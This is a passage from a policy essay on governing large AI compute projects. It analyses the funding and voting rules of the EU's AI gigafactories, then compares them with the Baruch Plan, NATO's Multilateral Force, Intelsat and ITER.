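If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments would match this, bringing public money to €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors. Only the first €1 billion from the EU is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027, which governments are still negotiating.

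Public authorities will not own any of the equipment. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the amendment let them either pay for part of it or promise to buy computing time of the same value, and that the call uses the second option. This leaves the companies with the risk of building late or over budget, and governments need not pay until a site works. However, EuroHPC will have less control over these sites than over its own supercomputers, because it will be a large customer with a contract and some special rights.

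### The deadline that moved

In October the Commission extended the call's deadline from 12 November to 3 December, after no bids had arrived, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Having no bids three weeks before a deadline means little, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The later extensions are more worrying. By mid-November the deadline for medium-sized sites was 4 February 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. At the end of the month the Commission moved the deadline for large sites again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

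By early December 2026, no winners had been chosen and no contracts signed. The Commission still planned to make awards in early 2027. That may be possible for the large sites, but the board is very unlikely to choose the medium-sized ones before spring.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, called the delay very regrettable in an interview published in Diário de Notícias as *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. She said that states had asked for more time to arrange their funding and get it through their parliaments. She added that an earlier call for expressions of interest had drawn 77 proposals, when the Commission had expected four or five. Expressing interest cost those companies very little, though, compared with a binding bid, which commits them to billions.

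Three participants in the application process told the news site Reporter that the industry's early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts told Reporter that the main problem was demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training models and running them, saying customers want closer to 30% for training and 70% for running. Bidders have an interest in better terms, but uncertain demand would explain their hesitation even if every government had its money ready. In Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, a manager at the Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace said that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

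### Governments that pay and governments that don't

The Netherlands gave the clearest refusal. In a letter of March 2026, two months after voting for the amendment, the Dutch government said its budget had no room for the necessary commitments. It preferred to develop AI infrastructure flexibly, without reserving large sums in advance for future gigafactories. The Armenian news site mitk.am reported the letter, adding that some other governments had already paid for AI factories and wanted to concentrate on those. The other states that did not sign were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, Romania and Slovenia.

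States that refuse still vote on where the gigafactories go, and their researchers and companies can apply for the EU's share of computing time. They give up a national share of that time, a site of their own and a place on the body that oversees each site. A government that doubts it will need much computing time could reasonably let others pay.

The 18 states that did promise money offered about €3 billion in total, according to mitk.am's account of a Commission document. Germany promised €1 billion, enough to match the EU's maximum for a large site in both phases. Spain, Italy, Portugal and Greece planned €200 million each, enough to match only the first phase. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia promised €100 million each for medium sites. Actual spending could be lower than the total, because most governments have tied their money to a particular bid and may not spend it if that bid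 loses.

Small states have mostly joined projects led by larger neighbours. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania support Poland's bid with a combined €36 million, including €1 million from Lithuania, and Ireland has promised €10 million for a site in France. In return, these states can get a smaller site linked to the main one, or computing time they could not have financed alone.

If Poland wins and these pledges decide the votes on the main site's oversight body, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania will get almost no formal power over the site. The Commission would have 50% of the votes, Poland 36.8%, and the other three 13.2% between them. Decisions need 75%, so the Commission and Poland could pass anything together, and nothing could pass without both. The other three states' votes could therefore never change a result, much like Luxembourg's in 1958. If they want a say, they should negotiate it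 before the hosting agreement is signed, since that agreement sets how the oversight body works.

A bid with more equal partners might treat small states better. Five companies, including Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia, plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Under the amendment, at least one location in such a project must be as large as a normal gigafactory, and each host is separately responsible for the EU money it receives. But the state with the largest site would probably pay the most and have the most votes.

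### What Canada can vote on

Canada could apply to join EuroHPC because it has been associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, since 2024. Its researchers gain access to the machines and can work with Europeans on joint projects.

Canada's voting rights depend heavily on the subject. Its vote counts as much as Germany's when the board sets the terms for using the EU's time on supercomputers, but it has no vote on which supercomputers to buy, who will host them or which gigafactories to support. On research, Canada votes at the first stage, where 18 of the 39 states can block a proposal, so the 12 non-EU members would need six EU states to join them to block one. Canada would also get votes on a particular supercomputer if it helped pay for the machine, but it could not host one.

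The 2026 amendment slightly weakened the position of non-EU members by leaving the EU states and the Commission to set the terms for using the EU's computing time at the gigafactories. Canadian researchers could therefore use a gigafactory under rules on which Canada had no vote. The EU may see this as fair, since it provides the sites, most of the public money and the law. A wider coalition that lets new members join would still have to settle how much say they get.

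The EU can exclude outside companies from a bidding group if their participation would threaten its security or autonomy. Their home country can sign a cooperation agreement that generally spares them these restrictions.

### American chips and American customers

The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so that the winning groups can get the processors they need. The letters followed a trade deal between the EU and the United States. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) lists dependence on American chips among the plan's main weaknesses. EuroHPC's amended mission says it should rely on European suppliers as far as possible, but they can so far supply few of the most advanced AI chips. A new American export rule could delay deliveries regardless of how the board voted.

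The think tank Open Future is more worried about who will use the sites. Public authorities will buy only part of the capacity, so each operator needs other large customers. Under the tender, these can include hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, most of which are American, and the services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the rest of the site. The project could therefore come to rely on income from American cloud companies, although it is meant to reduce dependence on them.

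Open Future also questions the assumption that European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale. It argues that by building ahead of demand, the EU pushes European AI towards models that require very large sites.

The Commission argues that private investors will not build such sites without some guaranteed income. In the tender, public authorities act as an anchor customer whose purchases make revenue more predictable. European demand is supposed to grow once the capacity exists. Bidders that start with a few large customers must show how and by when they will find others. The sites should also serve small companies, universities and public bodies that could not finance anything similar.

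Both sides could be right about different parts of a site. The public share of the computing time is under European rules, and it would be valuable in a shortage even if an American company rented another hall at the site. But if the EU and the states each pay the minimum for a full-sized EU contribution, that share is only 34%. The case for the rest depends on European customers appearing later, and doubts within the industry suggest this is far from certain.

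### What the board leaves to others

Every gigafactory will have a public oversight body, made up of the Commission and the states that help fund the gigafactory. The operator needs the body's approval before it signs an access agreement with a foreign organisation that raises security concerns, changes who controls the site, moves critical assets out of the EU or significantly changes the site's purpose. Otherwise the companies run the site themselves.

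As owner or customer, EuroHPC mainly decides who gets computing time and on what terms. Its voting rules do not cover how a frontier model should behave, including what it may refuse to do. The board also does not decide which dangerous abilities would justify stopping a training run or who may hold a copy of the weights. The EU regulates some of these matters through its AI Act, which applies to developers wherever they rent their computers.

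That is one reason why Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories, reject the Commission's comparison of the gigafactories with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN has its own treaty, long-term public funding and a shared research programme, and neither companies nor the Commission control it. The gigafactories will rent out capacity to people with programmes of their own. (A separate plan for a "CERN for AI" would nonetheless use the same legal form as EuroHPC.)

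EuroHPC comes closest to making a decision about a model when it awards free computing time. Under the 2026 amendment, it can hold competitions to give part of the EU's share of computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. The terms of each competition will determine whether they must also publish the weights. If they must, EuroHPC will have committed to an irreversible release when it awards the computing time, months before anyone can test what the finished model can do.

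## What will a state that holds most of the technology give up?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a coalition that included it would have a member that could easily do without the rest, which EuroHPC does not have. The other members would have to persuade the United States to accept votes it might lose.

American governments have faced this choice before with technologies in which they led. In 1946 they proposed international ownership of the dangerous parts of nuclear energy. In the early 1960s they offered their NATO allies a jointly crewed fleet armed with nuclear missiles, and in 1964 they agreed to own communications satellites together with other countries. Only the satellite agreement produced a working organisation.

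### The Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant directed American science during the Second World War. In September 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that the United States and Britain would keep their lead in nuclear weapons for three or four years at most, and that only an international agreement could protect them after that. Their thinking shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

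The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Governments could still use less dangerous technology, such as small research reactors, under licence. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* notes that the report relied on making the Authority the only owner of the technology and did not set out to outlaw nuclear weapons.

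International ownership would have made cheating easier to detect. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors visiting national plants would have had to work out what each government intended. If only the Authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it. The Authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so a state that seized the ones on its territory would have gained no great lead over the others. Reserving the largest AI training clusters for a joint body would have similar advantages.

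Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech, in which he told the delegates to choose between world peace and world destruction. Baruch had added a system of punishments to the original report. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister, relayed Baruch's list of violations, which included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto any penalty, but Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in these cases.

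Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this part of the plan unrealistic. The Soviet Union had few allies in the UN in 1946 and would have expected to lose most votes, so giving up its veto would have let its rivals make decisions about its own territory. Dean Acheson, the American official the original report is named after, thought the clause was pointless because punishing a great power meant war, and no voting rule could force states to go to war or prevent them from doing so. I think he was right, since the clause gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse the plan and added very little protection for the United States.

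The order of steps caused at least as much trouble. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Before that, the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its industry. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), quotes Gromyko's call to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. His draft treaty allowed three months to destroy the stocks, with controls to come later.

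Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing an exchange into small steps, so that a side that is cheated loses only a small part of what it promised. But much of what the two governments had to exchange was information, which neither could take back. American bombers would have had their targets once inspectors had located Soviet plants, and American scientists could not have made anyone forget how to build a bomb after explaining it. Model weights are just as hard for a state to take back after sharing them.

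On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto it was being asked to give up. The Council never put the plan into effect. In a later statement published by the United Nations, the Soviet delegation argued that the Commission's task had been to prohibit atomic weapons as well as to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

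Better terms might not have saved the plan. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Their own bomb programme was already under way. The United States also did little to win their trust. It exploded two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and on 1 August President Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner.

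The American offer gave away almost nothing in its first stage, though it was generous in its last. It also traded a lead that well-informed Americans expected to lose within a few years. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make such an offer.

### A fleet that nobody could fire alone

By 1960 West Germany had American nuclear weapons on its soil but little say in how NATO would use them. American officials worried that it might eventually want its own. The Multilateral Force was meant to give West Germany and other allies a share in a nuclear force without giving any of them a bomb.

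The version that governments discussed from 1963 consisted of 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. Every ship would have a crew from at least three countries, so that no government could order one home on its own. This was meant to share physical as well as formal control. In 1964 and 1965 an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed with a mixed crew from several NATO navies to test the idea, and the sailors managed well enough.

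The governments never settled who could order the missiles fired. Under the main American proposal, a launch required the consent of the United States and the other leading participants. West Germany was willing to pay around 40% of the cost, and some of its politicians hoped the American veto would eventually lapse. American officials hinted they might reconsider the veto if Western Europe united politically, but Congress would have had to change the law first.

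No voting rule for the fleet could satisfy both the Germans who wanted real control and the governments that feared it. With the veto, the fleet gave the allies very little. They could refuse to fire its 200 missiles, but they couldn't fire them if the United States refused, and the United States had many more missiles that it could fire without asking them. Without the veto, West Germany would have come much closer to having nuclear weapons, which alarmed the Soviet Union and many people in Britain, France and the United States.

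An AI coalition could repeat this mistake. If the United States gave its allies votes over one shared training cluster and kept several larger ones for itself, the allies could stop a dangerous training run only if it was on the shared cluster.

France refused to take part, and Britain proposed a different force in 1964, which prolonged the talks. That December President Johnson decided to stop pressing the allies. The plan was also an obstacle to a treaty with the Soviet Union against the spread of nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States had given it up.

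NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group instead, in December 1966. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had proposed that a small group of allied defence ministers discuss nuclear plans regularly. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent places, and other allies took turns in the rest. The allies received new information about American weapons and helped write guidelines for when NATO might use them. The American president still decided whether to fire American weapons.

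West Germany was therefore consulted but had no vote, and this cost it much less than a share of 25 ships would have. The Nuclear Planning Group still exists, and every NATO member except France belongs to it. Its long life suggests that allies value regular consultation even when they cannot overrule the leading state. They might accept a similar arrangement for AI, such as the right to see test results and comment before a developer releases a model. But consultation helps only if the leading state takes it seriously, and in a crisis there may be no time for it.

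### Votes in the first Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, gave its members votes over a valuable technology, although at first these votes gave them much less power than it seemed. President Kennedy promised a global satellite system in May 1961. The next year Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to develop one with other countries. Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of mostly West European states joined the United States in founding Intelsat in August 1964.

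The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full rules and the members' founding shares. Each member's share determined what it paid, how much of the satellites it owned and how many votes it had on the governing committee.

| Founding members | Votes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
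| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) puts the American share of Intelsat votes at 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%. The treaty's figure of 61.0% for the American share fits that minimum better. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could fall no lower than 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6%. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to about 49.9%.

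The founders based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which, Forethought notes, raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Guam. At talks in Geneva in June 1964, Soviet officials complained that the United States had based its majority on telephone calls and paid little attention to television, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. If votes in an AI coalition were weighted by compute, states that contribute something else would probably raise the same objection.

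The committee had to try to agree unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast could settle ordinary matters, and the United States had enough votes to do this alone. By the Banzhaf index, the other 18 founders had no power over these decisions. But the United States could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members together holding at least 8.5 votes to attend.

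Fourteen kinds of decision had a higher threshold, at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. They included the type of satellite, the main budgets, charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's fee for managing the system. The United States was the largest member and had 61 votes at the start, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had 39 votes between them and could pass nothing without the United States.

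Even with the combined 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States still needed four more votes from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could supply them alone, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. Europe could therefore block an important decision only if it stayed almost united.

After 60 days without a decision on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan could together provide exactly 8.5. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing these three into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. But the lower requirement applied only to the first satellites and the first global network. Decisions about anything later always needed the full 12.5.

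The Europeans' position weakened as the organisation grew. Suppose that new members from outside Europe hold a fraction *x* of the votes. The share of Canada, Australia and Japan shrinks to 8.5(1 − *x*), and the United States can avoid Europe altogether when

8.5(1 − *x*) + 100*x* ≥ 12.5

Once the newcomers' share reached about 4.4%, the United States could pass even the most important decisions without any European votes, if all the other non-European members supported it. The treaty let newcomers take almost four times that share. The Europeans could have prevented this by requiring a minimum number of European votes.

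The American minimum of just over half the votes guaranteed more than the veto Forethought describes. It also let the United States pass ordinary decisions alone, which was more valuable. A smaller share would have been enough for a veto. If the United States held *s*% of the votes, the other members could pass an important decision against its wishes only if 100 − *s* were at least *s* + 12.5, so any share above 43.75% would have blocked them.

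Most decisions were in fact unanimous, but as in other consensus bodies, members knew how a vote would have gone.

### The company that managed the satellites

COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system for everyone else. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. In a document on the later treaty, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives described the early Intelsat as a consortium that could act only through one of its members, COMSAT.

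COMSAT gave the United States two kinds of control. It managed the system, so it knew more about it than anyone who was supposed to supervise it, and it was the largest member, so it could win any ordinary vote about its own work. The partners' main protection was the list of 14 decisions, which covered the largest contracts and COMSAT's fee.

COMSAT was a private company, but the US government could tell it how to vote. A secret memorandum in the National Archives records officials discussing how to instruct it on a European proposal for regional satellites. A COMSAT executive had recommended voting for the proposal, and an official was inclined to disagree. A coalition that let an American AI company run its machines would need to ask who instructs the company as well as who owns it.

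The United States shared satellite technology quite generously. Members could use inventions from jointly financed contracts royalty-free, though only for the shared satellites. But the UK Foreign Office text excludes inventions relating to rockets. Rockets that launch satellites can also carry nuclear warheads, and no European country could yet launch a communications satellite. From 1965, American policy barred launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. The United States alone therefore controlled the launch of satellites that the members owned jointly.

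### What changed in 1973

The 1964 rules were meant to be temporary. Negotiations for permanent ones began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect four years later. The United Nations (1981) published its text.

| Subject | 1964 rules | 1973 rules |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | Based on use, with a maximum of 40% |
| Passing a decision | The United States alone on ordinary matters, with 12.5 more votes on important ones | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors except three |
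| American veto | Yes | No |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Separate international systems | Members had committed to a single global system | Members could build them after consultation |

A Board of Governors took over most decisions. Members' votes depended on how much they used the satellites, and the organisation recalculated the shares regularly, which avoided the IMF's problem of outdated shares. If a member's use entitled it to more than 40% of the votes, the board divided the excess equally among the other governors.

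The second way of passing a decision removed the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop any proposal from reaching two thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to block anything. The same rule meant that three other large users could not, by themselves, block a proposal the United States supported.

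The United States needed at least three other governors, with about 27% of the votes between them, to pass a measure. It also needed partners to block one, whereas it had previously decided most questions alone.

Intelsat also gave governments an Assembly in which each state had one vote. The Assembly could recommend general policies, but most of the practical power stayed with the Board of Governors, where votes were weighted by use and which controlled the budget and the satellites.

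The United States even gave up control over future changes to the treaty. Once the Assembly approved an amendment, it could take effect with the consent of either two thirds of the states, if they held two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states, whatever they had invested. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States can veto any attempt to remove its veto.

COMSAT gave up management more slowly. Its contract ran until early 1979, which gave Intelsat time to build up its own staff. At first, Intelsat's secretary general could observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington.

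Members could now build separate international systems, but first they had to consult the Assembly about technical compatibility and possible economic harm to Intelsat. The Assembly could only make recommendations, and negotiators disagreed about how to treat a favourable one that fell short of a two-thirds majority. In a letter published by the US State Department, an American official said his delegation would treat this as a negative finding. Under the other interpretation, a negative finding also needed a two-thirds majority. The difference mattered to the Europeans because they depended on American rockets, and the United States had told them what it would do after a negative finding.

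The United States launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, in 1974, but on the condition that it carry no commercial traffic. The Europeans had not gained independent access to space through votes, so they paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Intelsat was successful for a long time. It reached every continent by 1969, and Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout* reports that it had 109 members and cut its charges a dozen times over roughly its first 20 years. But its privileged position depended on continued American support. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it in 1984. Its members privatised it in 2001, after competition from other satellites and undersea cables had made it less important and the end of the Cold War had removed one of the main American reasons for supporting it.

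### Why the United States shared satellites

The United States needed other countries' cooperation, but not their money, to run an international satellite system. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, as much as the whole first system was expected to cost. But international calls required ground stations abroad, which other countries had to build or let someone else build, and states had to agree on radio frequencies in an international body where each had one vote. Forethought adds that Washington wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in poorer countries. Imposing a system on other countries would have served both aims badly.

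The US government had also decided against leaving satellites to the telephone company AT&T, which planned to serve mainly rich countries. AT&T favoured satellites in lower orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. Through Intelsat, the government got satellites that stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. This early choice probably mattered more to the government than keeping a majority forever. *Satellite communications*, a study from the London School of Economics, is more critical, arguing that the struggle for control before 1971 combined great haste with tight limits on what the technology could do.

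Even so, American negotiators first considered giving Europe much less. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) observed that renting channels to the Europeans would be simpler than letting them invest, and would leave the United States with the most control. European governments wanted to invest, and they improved their terms by negotiating together. COMSAT preferred to deal with them one at a time, but the *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* warned in March 1964 that this might be impossible. The Europeans wrote that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and the Americans soon agreed to meet them as a group.

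Keeping military satellites separate removed another obstacle. In early 1964 the US Defense Department wanted to use as much as half the capacity of the planned system. Sweden and Austria said they could not take part on those terms, according to Chayes, and a British diplomat reported that the European group thought the idea had no political chance. In the same collection of State Department documents, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser also warned that the plan would make US talk of peaceful cooperation look hypocritical. A senior congressman objected that the armed forces should not have to wait for a company and its foreign partners to choose a design.

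The Defense Department built its own satellite system instead. The 1973 treaty then exempted satellites used solely for national security from the rules on separate systems. Because the United States did not have to share control of its military messages, it could accept shared votes over telephone calls.

The last part of the bargain was the promise to renegotiate. The American position paper predicted that the country's bargaining power might be greatest in the early years, while it had a monopoly on rockets and communications technology. It also predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one. The United States got control when the most important technical choices were due, in exchange for promising its partners more influence later, when they expected to be stronger.

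The promise was legally rather weak. Under the 1964 agreement, the committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members aimed to have new rules in force by 1970, but if they failed to agree, the old rules continued indefinitely. Under the 1971 text, the new rules could not take effect unless members holding two thirds of the shares accepted them, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to sign.

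The United States signed anyway, and the new rules took effect in 1973, three years behind schedule. American officials had expected from the start to give up some control, and they still wanted a single system with many members. Partners in an AI coalition might face a leader less willing to share control. They could ask for rules that expire on a fixed date, or for the leader's share of the votes to fall automatically if the talks fail. A leader that means to keep its promise should find either fairly easy to accept.

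### Are satellites a good guide to AI?

MacAskill and Hadshar use this history to argue for a similar organisation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They argue that Intelsat is a promising model if governments centralise AGI development, but they don't claim that governments should do so.

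One objection is that satellites were much less important than AGI. A state with a lead in communications satellites could sell telephone calls and win prestige, while a state with a lead in AGI might gain a lasting advantage in almost everything, including war, and so would have far more to lose by sharing control. Intelsat would then show only that the United States will share a technology when it has little to lose by sharing.

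In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Hadshar reply that larger benefits could make agreement easier, since even a small share of an enormous gain would be worth having. This is a good argument that allies would accept unequal terms. It is less convincing about the leader, which could keep the whole gain by refusing to share. The argument also works better for money than for military power, because a state cannot make itself safe by owning a small share of its rival's advantage.

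They accept that military uses are a serious problem. Their main suggestion is to limit full membership to a few close allies, perhaps the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. Other states could join with more restricted access to the technology. They also say AI might help members check that nobody is using a shared model for military purposes.

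A small membership would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would not separate military from civilian technology as Intelsat did. The same model can answer customers' questions, write software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Intelsat's members could share the satellites while the United States kept its rockets. With AI, the closest equivalent is probably for the leader to share access to a model but keep the weights, which would make its partners something between members and customers.

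Governments were also more involved in satellites than they have been in AI. The American government had paid for much of the early research and controlled every American rocket, whereas private companies own most of today's AI chips and models. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important for security. But a government that wanted to offer shares in a frontier model today would first have to get them from a company.

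Partners may have more bargaining power over AI than the Europeans had over satellites in 1964. The Europeans had no satellites or rockets to match the American ones, and they dropped the idea of threatening to build a rival system because they knew they couldn't. The United States now depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. MacAskill and Hadshar think this could produce fairer terms, though it might also slow the talks, since partners with more to offer can hold out for longer. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have the most to gain from holding out, but Britain or Canada would find it harder to show that the United States needs them.

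## How have joint projects settled fights over sites, money and work?

Intelsat's partners had to bargain with a leader that could have gone ahead without them. In many joint projects no member is that strong, and the members fight one another over who hosts the project, who pays and whose companies get the contracts. CERN, the European Space Agency (ESA), the aircraft maker Airbus and ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, had all of these fights and settled them in different ways.

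### Cadarache or Rokkasho

By the end of 2003, the six parties planning ITER had a finished design and two possible sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. China and Russia backed the French site, while the United States and South Korea backed the Japanese one, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). Counting Europe and Japan, which each backed their own site, the parties were split three to three. Even a majority decision would have been risky, because a losing party could have withheld its money.

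Agreement took another 18 months. ITER's *28 June 2005* describes how negotiators broke the deadlock by offering whichever side lost a package of other fusion projects. The European Union and Japan then set out what each role would involve in *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005), which is dated 5 May and does not name the winner. On 28 June the Parties to the ITER Negotiations (2005) declared Cadarache the site.

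| | Host (Europe) | Non-host (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction costs | 50%, plus preparing the site | 10% |
| Components made by its industry | 40% | 20% |
| Staff | 40% | 20% |
| Other fusion projects in Japan | Pays €339 million | Pays €339 million |
| Director-General | Supports a Japanese candidate | Proposes the candidate |

Europe also agreed to hold many of the governing council's meetings in Japan and to support Japan as the site of a later demonstration reactor. It accepted voting weights that would stop the host from dominating.

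Negotiating over roles before assigning them makes it easier to find a fair payment. Suppose hosting is worth €600 million to one state and €400 million to another, after all costs, and the host pays the other state €*x* million. The first state is willing to host rather than be paid if 600 − *x* is at least *x*, and the second is willing to be paid rather than host if *x* is at least 400 − *x*. With any payment from €200 million to €300 million, neither state would prefer the other's role.

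The real negotiators had probably guessed by May who would play which role. Japan also had reasons besides compensation to give way. ITER's team leader, Yasuo Shimomura, told Physics Today that Japan really wanted the project and that more delay would have damaged fusion research.

### A reactor in pieces

India joined after the site decision, and the cost shares became about 45.5% for Europe and 9.1% for each of the other six members, which kept the ratio of five to one. According to ITER, members provide 90% of their contributions in kind, as finished components instead of money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders the parts, usually from its own industry.

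Contributions in kind let a government spend its money at home and learn how to build part of a fusion reactor. The member also has to cover any overruns, because it owes the component regardless of its cost. But because the members all wanted to learn, they divided up work that a single manufacturer might have done more easily.

The reactor's vacuum vessel, for example, consists of nine steel sectors that must fit together to within a few millimetres. Europe was originally to make seven and South Korea two. South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016 and delivered its last sector in November 2024. Europe's last one arrived only in October 2026, 16 years after work on its sectors began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). For the part that removes heat and waste from the reactor, Japan, Europe and Russia send components to China, which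 assembles them and ships them to France.

The director who has to put all this together has limited power over the people making it. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the consent of the members concerned to move a component to another member. The council must be unanimous on the main management structure, the staff rules and the voting weights, as well as on the decisions mentioned earlier, such as the total budget and cost shares. On most other matters it seeks consensus and then votes, with each member's vote weighted by its contribution. Under a simple majority, Europe could pass anything with the support of one partner, while all six other members would have to unite to outvote it. This explains why Japan wanted a promise about the weights.

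Europe also has to agree to any council decision on safety and licensing, so the other members can't outvote the host on risks to its own population. The French nuclear regulator has separate powers, which it used in early 2022 to halt assembly temporarily over radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

### What the bargain cost

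ITER's members disagreed about whether to set aside extra time and money for problems. Some thought a reserve was ordinary prudence for a new kind of machine, while others thought managers would simply spend it. ITER reports that the members settled on no reserve, so the plan assumed everything would work the first time.

By 2013 an outside review had found weak leadership and poor cooperation between ITER's central organisation and the domestic agencies, and warned that the project might drift out of control, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The first two directors-general were both Japanese, because the members had extended Japan's consolation prize to a second appointment. The second, Osamu Motojima, said he could not always appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. The council's chairman disagreed, saying that Motojima had the power but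 did not always resist political pressure. On either account, governments treated senior jobs as part of the bargain.

ITER's members chose a new director-general in 2015 and created a board to bring him together with the heads of the domestic agencies. A year later they moved the original 2018 target for the first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place) to 2025, but that date also proved impossible. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the 2016 timetable with the present one.

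| Milestone | 2016 timetable | 2024 timetable |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay to first operation is less serious than it looks, because the 2034 start will involve real research. The date for fusion with deuterium alone has not changed, while full magnetic energy has been delayed by three years and operation with deuterium and tritium by four. But the 2016 timetable was already late. ITER's main goal, producing ten times as much fusion power as goes into heating the plasma, is now planned for 2044. In June 2026 the council said the project was progressing well under the 2024 timetable (ITER, 2026).

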